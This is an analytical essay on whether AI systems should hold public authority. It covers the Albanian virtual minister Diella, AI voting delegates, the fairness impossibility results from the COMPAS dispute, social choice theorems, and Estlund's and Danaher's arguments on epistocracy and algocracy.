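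METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, that length was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software, and a benefits office could not accept a 50% success rate. But the figures show that a case against AI authority needs reasons that would still hold if the systems improved further.

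### Proposals for an AI-run administration

Governments often fail to carry out policies that nobody disputes. A parliament can vote for a housing benefit, and families can still wait months for it because the benefits office is short of staff. Advocates who stress state capacity say AI would let governments do what voters have already asked for.

*The Agentic State* (2025), by former Estonian government chief information officer Luukas Ilves and several colleagues, is a detailed proposal of this kind. Officials would specify the result they want and the limits that apply, and agentic AI systems, or agents, would do much of the work in areas such as public services, procurement and checking whether firms obey regulations. A family that qualified for housing benefit, for example, might receive it without applying. The approach resembles O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation, though O'Reilly relied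 on ratings and sensors, while agents can also read files and write letters.

The United Arab Emirates plans to go further. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which will use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services and to propose amendments. The government expects this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, wants to automate all its government processes by 2027. The UAE has no elected parliament with the power to block a law, so it can adopt such a system more easily than a democracy could. In the United States, the DOGE programme of 2025 combined AI tools with deep staff cuts, which is different from using AI to expand what a government can do.

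Engin and colleagues accept most of the argument that AI could make the state more capable, but they do not want to hand government over to it. They think a state needs both ability and legitimacy, and call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". They leave open whether AI agents lack judgement, but argue that a human being must remain answerable for a "non-delegable core" of decisions, however good the systems become.

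### Models as judges

Officials and courts also make law in small ways when they interpret it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal essay first drafted in 2024, argues that AI models already do something similar, though he does not propose that they write statutes. He says they act like judges, interpreting language and choosing between courses of action, and that it is a mistake to think of them only as aids to human judges.

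Caputo starts from a simplified account of a judge's work. The judge looks for rules in statutes, then for patterns in earlier cases, and extends those patterns to the dispute in front of her. If several extensions fit equally well, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Later judges then draw on her ruling. A language model similarly finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new request. If several answers fit, the choice depends on how its developers have aligned it with human values. One alignment method, Constitutional AI, trains a model on a list of written principles, while another gives it a collection of decided cases to reason from. He compares the first to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges interpret law in the light of principles, and the second to Cass Sunstein's theory that they reason by analogy from case to case.

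The comparison suggests how an AI system could come to make law without anyone giving it that power. Suppose the law gives priority for a flat to anyone "without secure accommodation", and a model processes ten thousand applications. It has to decide whether a friend's sofa counts as secure. Its reading will affect thousands of people, and lawyers will advise their clients accordingly. If judges may fill such gaps, advocates can ask why a model that gives reasons and treats like cases alike should not.

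But the analogy is weaker in one important way. A precedent binds a judge because an earlier court had authority, and she can be wrong about what it requires, whereas training data influence a model's output whether or not the people who wrote them had any authority. Caputo recognizes the danger of giving power to either kind of decision-maker. He asks how a society can hold powerful actors to democracy and public reason in situations lawmakers did not foresee, and he thinks that both law and AI should make people better able to pursue their own goals.

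### Software that votes for its owner

César Hidalgo, who studies collective decisions and the growth of economies, wants AI to represent citizens rather than govern them. In a 2018 TED talk, he argued that direct democracy fails because nobody has time to read every bill, and that representative democracy forces millions of people with different views to share one politician. He proposed giving each citizen a software delegate. People would choose a program from an open market and decide what data to give it, such as questionnaire answers or their reading habits. The delegate would predict how its owner would vote on each bill. Owners could let it vote automatically or approve each vote first. Hidalgo suggested starting with small experiments rather than in national parliaments.

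The idea extends existing forms of delegation, such as the Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback, in which members passed their votes to people they trusted. In a handbook chapter summarised by Pournaras and colleagues, Nimrod Talmon and colleagues propose that AI could help voters choose such proxies by matching them with people who hold similar views. AI could also fill in the missing preferences of voters who have considered only some of the options.

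In 2024, Hidalgo tested part of his proposal with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi. They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election and trained language models on some of the answers. The models predicted a person's remaining choices better than a rule that assumed people always agree with their preferred candidate. Adding a model's predictions to the answers from a sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone.

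Whether AI delegates' errors change the result of a vote depends on the direction of those errors. Suppose 60% of citizens support a bill. If delegates misread a quarter of supporters and a quarter of opponents, they will report 55% support and the bill will still pass. But if they misread 30% of supporters and only 10% of opponents, they will report 46% support and the bill will fail. Adding more citizens doesn't help, because this bias doesn't average out. It could easily arise if most delegates ran on the same few models.

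A delegate also predicts what its owner would think now, but a debate might change the owner's mind. Hidalgo's supporters can reply that most members of parliament also rarely change their votes after a debate, and that a citizen can override a delegate but not a representative. The idea has some public support. In a 2021 survey of 11 countries by IE University in Spain, 51% of European respondents favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, though most respondents in Britain were opposed.

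### Albania's virtual minister

Several governments have given AI systems official titles. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister presented an AI system called Ion as an honorary adviser that would collect citizens' opinions from social media. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Kazakhstan's state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that a system called SKAI would be a voting member of its board.

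Albania's Diella is the best-known case. It began as a chatbot that helped people find public services on the government's e-Albania portal. AKSHI, the state's information agency, developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it to "minister" and tasked it with cleaning up public procurement, the tenders through which the state buys goods and services. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (quoted in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* connects the appointment with Albania's hope of joining the European Union by 2030. The EU's central demand has been that Albania deal with corruption.

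The case for Diella is the simplest form of the argument from human error. Rama said that Diella never sleeps, needs no pay and has no personal interests. A machine has no relatives who could profit from a contract. But someone can also rig a tender before evaluation begins, by writing requirements that only one company can meet, and an incorruptible evaluator will then give the contract to that company.

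The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet did not list Diella as a minister, and instead made Rama responsible for setting up the "virtual minister" and keeping it running. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, according to DW. An information technology specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot". The government published nothing about the system's training data or who supervised it.

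El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* cites a September 2026 investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear a year later. The head of the public procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI. They allege that its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros, and a court put the agency's director under house arrest. There is no sign that anyone used Diella for wrongdoing. Advocates can cite the affair as proof that people run procurement badly, though critics can answer that people still control the machine.

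Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees on Diella in Albania's Constitutional Court, which rejected their case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court found Diella to be a platform that serves as a tool for processing data, without legal personality or a seat in the cabinet. The court held that using a technology cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. Whoever legally holds a power remains responsible for anything an official does with it through AI, so a firm that loses a tender would have to complain about the authority that awarded it. The court also set conditions for using AI in public administration, including a clear legal basis and human oversight. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh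 vendimin* (2026), authorities must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

The court did not examine the merits of the challenge because it held that the decrees concerned one named office-holder and laid down no general rule. Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have ruled that an AI system cannot exercise a minister's functions, which require a person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also did not accept that calling Diella a minister was merely a matter of image. The majority avoided the problem by finding that Diella had never been a minister in the legal sense.

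Rama has since revised the plan. In November 2026 he presented a new system of centralised purchasing in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms don't have to gather papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. A second system, Gjoni, will handle a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports Rama as saying that, contrary to early statements about the project, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. The economy minister gave autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (2026).

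So far, Diella has informed citizens and supplied them with documents, which puts it near the low end of the scale of delegation. Giving the chatbot a title won the government worldwide attention. But its use has not tested whether an AI system awards contracts more honestly than officials do, so neither side can yet cite it as evidence on that point.

### Choosing the institutions we have

If critics call these proposals solutionist, advocates reply that keeping present institutions is also a choice, and one that harms people. Some defendants wait in jail even though they would have returned to court. In Flint, some families drank water from lead pipes for longer than necessary. Such harms attract less blame than a machine's mistakes because nobody recently decided to cause them, but that doesn't make them less harmful to the people who suffer them.

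Selbst and colleagues faulted designers who never compare their model with using no model. Advocates say that critics often make the opposite mistake by comparing a real model with an ideal official, when they should compare it with a real official, such as the Miami judge who approved 5% of Colombian claims. He too had an answer to the disputed question of how much benefit of the doubt an asylum seeker deserves, but nobody had voted on it and applicants could not read it anywhere. If a practice is judged by whether it builds in an answer and makes it hard to challenge, an official's unspoken habits can be worse than a published formula.

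The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect mere attachment to the status quo. Under this test, people who reject both a change in one direction and a change in the other should explain why the present position is the best one. Someone who opposes making asylum decisions more consistent would presumably not want them to become less consistent either. Advocates could try a similar exercise with the city flat. They could ask residents to imagine that the city had used a published formula for twenty years, and that someone proposed replacing it with a dozen caseworkers who ranked the three households differently depending on who was on duty. Residents who would refuse that change need a reason other than habit for opposing the formula today.

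Critics may have a reason to oppose giving AI systems more authority, for example that applicants have a right to a decision-maker who answers to them. They can also argue that the harm done by present institutions supports reform in general, and that hiring more judges or training them better may help as much as software would. Advocates accept that AI has to be compared with those reforms too, and ask only that people who favor caution justify it as they would any other policy. In the advocates' view, a council that rejects a better forecast should publish what harm it expects the refusal to cause and who will bear it.

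## Can a technical method settle a conflict of values?

The city's housing score is an easy example for critics because its weights are plainly a matter of choice. It does not prove that technical tools can never settle a question of values, since a better method might find weights that everyone has reason to accept. But economists and computer scientists have proved that no method can satisfy certain sets of reasonable demands at once. These theorems are the strongest formal support for the claim that technical tools cannot settle such questions, although they support less than critics sometimes conclude.

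### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica criticised the error rates of COMPAS, a court algorithm that scores defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. Using records from Broward County, Florida, ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with such a score went on to reoffend.

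Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they were using different measures of fairness, which no imperfect tool could have satisfied together in that population. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
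- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them high risk. The other (1 − *p*)*N* do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly labels FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* of them high risk. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong to correct high-risk labels is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the number of correct ones must give that ratio, and rearranging the equation gives Chouldechova's identity:

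FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The table applies it to two groups with different base rates and a tool that has the same PPV and FNR for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 (*p* = 50%) | 200 (*p* = 20%) |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 350 of 500 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
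| FNR | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| FPR | 150 of 500 = **30%** | 60 of 800 = **7.5%** |

In each group, 30% of the high-risk labels are wrong. But group A has more high-risk labels, so it has more wrong ones, and it has fewer people who will not reoffend. As a result, someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B.

Removing the gap by raising group B's false positive rate to 30% would mean labelling another 180 non-reoffenders high-risk, after which only 37% of group B's high-risk labels would be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 7.5% instead, while keeping 70% of its high-risk labels correct, would mean missing 82.5% of its reoffenders. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS had to have unequal error rates at any cutoff where its labels were equally reliable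 for both groups. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher cutoff they suggested.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their first condition was calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk in each group should reoffend. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Human decision-makers face the same conflict, including a judge who assesses defendants one at a time and whose error rates may never be calculated.

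### Ways round the conflict

Using a different cutoff for each group can equalise errors. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), where the base rates are 50% and 30%, a lower cutoff for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. But then two people with the same score can get different labels because they belong to different groups, which many people would call unfair.

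*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes another approach, which is to keep the scores calibrated and equalise errors only in the decisions based on them. This is possible in some cases, but by Chouldechova's identity the final labels will be less reliable for one group than for the other. Removing group membership from the data does not solve the problem either. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when base rates differ, data that contain no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, have no predictive value.

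Officials may accept an approximate solution. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites evidence that a tool can come close to satisfying several criteria if people tolerate small violations, and that this gets easier as the tool becomes more accurate. Someone still has to decide how large a violation is acceptable.

A more promising reply is that the purpose of a decision shows which measure matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because a missed case gets no further attention. For detention it suggests equal false positive rates, because each false positive jails someone who would not have offended. This reasoning helps, but it is moral reasoning about which mistakes hurt whom. False negatives also hurt people when a court releases someone who then commits a violent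 crime. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive, and a court that used the higher figure would jail many more people.

Better data might reduce some conflicts. Studies of reoffending usually count new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, part of the measured difference in reoffending rates comes from those unequal arrests, and researchers could try to correct for it.

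The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that the conflict is less serious than it looks. In his thought experiment, each person carries a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, and a program predicts each toss from the mark. People are assigned at random to two rooms. The program treats everyone as fairly as possible, but its error rates will differ between the rooms if one happens to hold more coins biased towards heads. Hedden concluded that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, and that of the usual statistical criteria only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. An opponent could reply that a criminal record is not much like a mark on a coin, because poverty and past policing helped to produce it. If Hedden is right, a philosophical argument, rather than a technical method, can settle a dispute that the mathematics left open.

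### When votes go round in circles

If the councillors cannot find the right weights, they could vote. Suppose three councillors each rank the applicants by a different column of the housing table, one by need, one by waiting time and one by local ties. The couple with children would then beat each of the other applicants by two votes to one. But suppose the councillor who cares most about local ties moves the woman on the sofa above the couple, because the couple at least have their own flat.

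| Councillor's priority | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Woman | Couple | Porter |
| Waiting | Couple | Porter | Woman |
| Local ties | Porter | Woman | Couple |

Now the woman beats the couple, the couple beat the porter and the porter beats the woman, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the council votes on two applicants and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses who gets the flat.

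Giving points for each place on a councillor's list avoids cycles, but the winner can then depend on whether a losing candidate stays in. Suppose five councillors award two points to their first choice and one to their second, a method known as the Borda count. Three rank the couple first, the woman second and the porter third, while two rank the woman first, the porter second and the couple third. The woman wins with seven points to the couple's six. If the porter withdraws, the couple beat the woman by three votes to two, although no councillor has changed how they rank the two.

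In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule based on rankings has some such fault. He considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without cycles, and he made four demands:

- The rule should work whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should put it higher.
- The collective order of two options should depend only on how individuals order those two.
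- No single person should dictate the result.

No rule meets all four.

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between freedom and optimisation. In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One is a prude who would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the prude won't and the other man will, although both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Sen proved that no rule can always give people even this much control over their private lives and always avoid results that everyone likes less than some alternative.

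Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld infer from Sen's result that rights to freedom should generally take priority over optimisation. They cite Condorcet and Arrow in arguing against replacing parliaments with constant online voting, which they think could lead to chaos. In their view, parliaments usually avoid cycles because a coalition agreement leaves only one proposal with a chance of winning a majority. They add that politicians who have to defend their votes in public find it harder to vote tactically.

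This is a reasonable defence of parliaments, but it doesn't show that software is worse. Arrow's theorem applies equally to a council, a jury and a computer. A coalition avoids voting cycles because party leaders have already narrowed the options, and an online system could narrow them too.

Cycles are also rarer in practice than random rankings would suggest. They cannot arise if everyone sees the options as points on a line, such as from low to high spending, and prefers options nearer to their own favourite. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's rankings tended to move closer to this pattern after they discussed an issue together. Discussion may therefore do more to prevent cycles than a better voting rule would.

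Arrow's proof also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If people could report how much each option matters to them on a scale that means the same for everyone, adding up their reports would avoid his result. But it is hard to know whether one person's eight equals another's. Even with comparable numbers, the city would have to choose between helping whoever is worst off and helping whoever would gain most.

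### What summaries leave out

Before anyone can score or rank applicants, someone has to decide what to record about them. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that markets, bureaucracies and AI models all rely on lossy summaries, which keep some features of a situation and discard the rest. No large society could work without these summaries. But different ones benefit different people, so the choice of what to leave out affects who has power.

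Their example comes from William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, the city's grain traders used a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to earn a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking scheme worked against them.

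Farrell and Shalizi think AI could make such grievances even harder to express. A language model's internal summaries may not match any concept people have words for. An applicant who can complain that a housing form leaves out damp would struggle to complain about a pattern nobody can name. Developers also train statistical models to do well on average, which tends to make them worse at unusual cases. A model that summarises thousands of public comments may find the common themes but miss the one comment that reports a problem nobody had considered.

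Because the council's software discards information, the council should know what is discarded and who chose to discard it. Caseworkers also simplify and forget things, so this loss of information does not show that people should decide instead of machines.

Measures of ethical values leave out part of what those values mean. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) count more than 21 technical definitions of fairness and argue that such measures can give false assurance that a system respects the value being measured. The measures can also conflict with one another. For the 2020 census, the United States protected privacy by adding random noise to published figures. According to an analysis that Datta and colleagues cite, this method lowered the population figures for Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on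 average. Reservations rely on those figures for federal money.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that optimisation has no objective way to weigh goals that lack a common measure. American officials who ran work programmes during the Depression had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. An optimiser could have found the best plan only after someone had decided how much of one goal to trade for the other.

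Economists sometimes estimate such rates from behaviour, using the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. American agencies use the results to value each death they prevent at more than ten million dollars. This helps an agency treat road safety and clean air consistently. But workers with little money may accept danger for less pay, which is a poor reason for the state to spend less on protecting them.

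### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers think there are no exchange rates between values. Isaiah Berlin argued in the 1950s that liberty, equality and other ultimate goods can conflict, that no single standard ranks them, and that a society loses something of real value whichever it chooses.

Joseph Raz gave a more precise definition, under which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One test is to improve one of them slightly. If the couple and the porter had exactly equal claims to the flat, an extra month on the waiting list should put the couple ahead. Many people who cannot rank the two households would say the extra month doesn't settle the matter, which suggests that the claims were not equal.

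A system that gives each household a number cannot represent a case in which neither household has the better claim and their claims are not equal, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". She thinks people can still choose between them rationally, by committing themselves to one. A city that commits itself to the families who have waited longest shapes its own character, even if a different commitment would have been just as reasonable.

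Other philosophers reject this account and suggest that people who cannot rank the households do not know enough, or that "better claim" is vague in the way "tall" is. The test of small improvements does not rule out either explanation. If ignorance is the cause, a better-informed system might find a ranking that people have missed.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that computers cannot model moral dilemmas because their results are always unambiguous. But a programmer can have the software report that it found no ranking, or return a list in which some households have no order. They also apply their rule against trading one life for another to a scene in the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot pulls a man with a 45% chance of survival from a sinking car and leaves a girl with an 11% chance in another. The rule is less useful here than in the case of the injured motorcyclist. A rescuer who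 can reach only one car must still choose, and a rule against comparing the two people gives her no basis for choosing.

Incommensurability also supports the critics' case less than they might hope. If the couple and the porter are on a par, neither an official nor a machine can discover which has the better claim. That alone is no reason to prefer an official to a lottery or a program.

### Learning values from people

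Advocates of AI can reply that nobody has to write down the weights, because a system can learn them. Developers of language models show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a second model, which tends to score preferred answers higher. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

This procedure is in effect a voting rule. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that when people disagree for reasons that are not recorded in the model's data, standard versions of the method rank answers by the Borda count, the points system under which the porter's withdrawal changed the order of the other two households. Learning from people therefore still requires a choice about how to combine their views, and it can hide the fact that someone made that choice.

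People's preferences may also differ from what a state should do. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants around the world tended to favour the young over the old, more strongly in some countries than in others. In 2017, a German government commission ruled out any distinction by age in such crashes. The data show that many people would disagree with the commission, but they do not show that the commission was wrong.

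Other systems preserve disagreement instead of averaging it. In "jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues presented in 2022, a model predicts how each of many people would judge a case, such as whether an online comment is abusive. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance how many women it includes, and the system reports that jury's predicted verdict. When content moderators and similar professionals chose the juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The user must still decide who should be on the jury, but the method makes that choice visible, which is an advantage over a single average.

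AI can also help people to agree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine, which uses the opinions of a small group to draft a statement that all its members might endorse, then revises it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and on average their views were closer together afterwards. This is the best evidence that a technical method can reduce a conflict of values as well as describe one. But a statement that everyone endorses may be as vague as a party's promise of affordable housing, and the people allocating a flat still have to choose one household.

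### Sorting decisions by type

Technical methods may settle most of the state's daily decisions, even if they leave some questions of value open. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) divides administrative decisions into three types and gives AI a different role in each.

| Type of decision | Example | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of cases under fairly clear rules | Does an applicant's illness meet the legal definition of disability? | Process applications, flag unusual cases and explain results |
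| Technical rules based on complex evidence | How much fine dust may the air contain? | Summarise evidence and make experts' assumptions easier to check |
| Major trade-offs between values | How should the state balance drug safety against patients' access? | Show the options and who would gain or lose |

Caputo sees the greatest danger in the last type. He warns of "values laundering", in which a system makes a choice between values look like a neutral calculation. He would leave such choices to democratic institutions, because he thinks no technical system, however capable, can supply the legitimacy they need. He sees more promise in the middle type. A recent American revision of the limit on fine dust changed one number, but it took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments. AI could make such a record much easier for judges and citizens to examine.

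The typology is useful, but real decisions often belong to more than one type. As Caputo acknowledges, officials setting an air-quality rule must decide how much cost is justified for a given reduction in risk. Even with disability claims, the agency must choose between approving more doubtful claims to avoid wrongful refusals and refusing more of them to protect its budget. If claims from two groups are valid at different rates, Chouldechova's identity applies as well. Caputo proposes that agencies estimate error and bias rates by checking samples of cases, but someone has to decide which differences in those rates are acceptable.

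Governments would therefore do better to sort the parts of a decision than whole decisions. A legislature could set the acceptable balance of errors for disability claims and let software process the claims within it. Caputo notes that Congress often cannot or will not decide such matters, so agencies decide them without clear authority. Officials who leave a trade-off to the legislature may wait years while existing practice continues.

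### What would count against the negative claim

Technical methods can narrow a conflict of values without choosing between the values. Suppose analysts test forty sets of housing weights and find that thirty of them leave more people on the street and make families wait longer than some other set would. The council can drop those thirty without deciding how to weigh need against waiting time. If a fourth household scored highest on need, waiting and local ties, the city could house it first and postpone the argument about weights. Some apparent conflicts of value are also disagreements about facts. Two councillors who disagree about a waiting-time rule may both want to reduce homelessness but expect different results from the rule.

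In the remaining conflicts, people agree on the facts, and each option is better in some respect. The theorems show that no method can satisfy every reasonable demand in such cases, but they do not show that every answer is equally good. People might have reasons to give up one demand and keep another. A technical method can include those reasons in a calculation once people have accepted them, but the calculation alone does not show that people should accept them.

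The claim that a technical method cannot settle a conflict of values would be in doubt if a system led well-informed opponents to the same answer on a disputed question, and they could explain afterwards why they had changed their minds. Agreement alone would not be enough, because a persuasive system might produce agreement on almost anything. To test for this, researchers could instruct the same system to argue for the opposite answer with another group. If that group agreed just as readily, the result would show only that the system was persuasive. If people accepted one answer and resisted the other, whatever views they started from, critics would have to take seriously the possibility that the system had found a better argument.

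A harder test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1700, when slavery was legal across much of the world, and see whether it could reach by reasoning the conclusion that slavery is wrong. Success would be some evidence that a machine can make moral progress and not just repeat the opinions of its time. But some people already condemned slavery in 1700, so researchers would have to show that the model had not simply copied them.

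## Must public authority rest with human decision-makers?

Suppose a computer system ranks housing applicants as well as the best officials in the country. Its forecasts are accurate, and councillors who examine its choices usually come to agree with them. The city now proposes to let the system set the housing rules as well as apply them. Anyone who still objects needs a reason that does not depend on the system's mistakes.

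### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, and denies only that this entitles them to rule. His argument does not rely on the objection some democrats would make, that politics has no right answers or that nobody knows them better than anyone else. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares politics with medicine. Nobody would choose a treatment by vote, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so even a surgeon who is right about the diagnosis may not operate against the patient's will. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to command them needs some other basis, and Estlund thinks knowledge alone is not enough.

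He made the same point in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. If whoever knows best may make and enforce the law, then whether Catholics have a right to rule would depend only on whether they are correct. Replacing Catholics with economists or a language model would not improve the argument.

Estlund requires a justification for political power to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He leaves the exact boundary open, but he counts many mistaken views as qualified and excludes crazy and vicious ones. An atheist's objection to Catholic rule therefore carries weight even if the pope really knows God's will, while a racist's objection to equal rights carries none.

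Estlund also argues that fairness is not enough to give democracy authority. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence over the result, since no one has any, and it costs less than an election, but few people would accept it as a way to make law. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury was wrong, and neighbours should not punish someone whom a jury acquitted. Verdicts have this force partly because trials tend to find the truth, although any particular verdict may be mistaken. Similarly, he argues, democracy has authority because it does better than chance and is the most reliable procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view.

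A machine is a harder case for this theory than Catholics or economists. Estlund suspects that no ranking of citizens by who knows better would be generally acceptable. But a forecasting system does not rank any citizen above another, and anyone can check its record, so a reasonable person may have little reason to reject its forecasts. A system that chose the housing weights would have no such record, and its choice would depend on the people who trained it, whom others can reasonably distrust. Estlund's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI legislator than against an AI forecaster.

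His critics think the acceptability test rules out too much. Mulligan argues that such objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents Jason Brennan's reply. He grants that expertise gives nobody a right to power but argues that incompetence can take such a right away. If he is right, a city might have grounds to exclude badly informed people from a decision, but it would still need a separate argument for replacing them with a machine.

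### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The legal philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to software. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. Officials may still supervise everything in such a system. Danaher worries mainly that the grounds for public decisions will become too complex for people to understand, and less about secret data collection.

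He begins with the case for epistocracy, which he takes from Estlund:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and we ought to judge the legitimacy of public decisions by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
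4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority rests with those who know best.

Estlund had in mind a stable elite of generally superior judges. Danaher follows Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) in thinking this too narrow, because a group might know best about a single question for a short time. This broader idea also covers software. A tax office may prefer a program because it finds evasion better than inspectors do, and a welfare office may prefer another for its own reasons. Each choice can look sensible, so people may not notice how much authority they have handed over.

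Danaher then gives his own argument:

5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
7. Therefore, that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He supports premise 5 by rejecting both the view that only outcomes matter and the view that only procedure matters. The first would let a court treat a witness cruelly to get at the truth, and the second would let it reach terrible decisions as long as it was respectful. He also says that people need to understand more than a program's purpose. If a program looks for likely tax evaders, for example, citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code.

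Danaher illustrates premise 6 with an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so a book may lie beside a saucepan. Workers know that this saves room, but they cannot find anything unless the software plots their route. Danaher fears that public administration will also come to rely on systems that people cannot follow. Trade secrets hide some systems, others learn rules that their own programmers cannot explain, and most are built on older software written by other people. He answers the objection that programmers would then be the real rulers by arguing that this would be epistocracy again, and that some systems are beyond the programmers' understanding too.

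Premise 6 is true of only some systems. For example, a housing score with three published weights is easier to understand than the judgement of a dozen caseworkers. The argument therefore counts only against opaque systems, and a government could answer it by refusing to use them.

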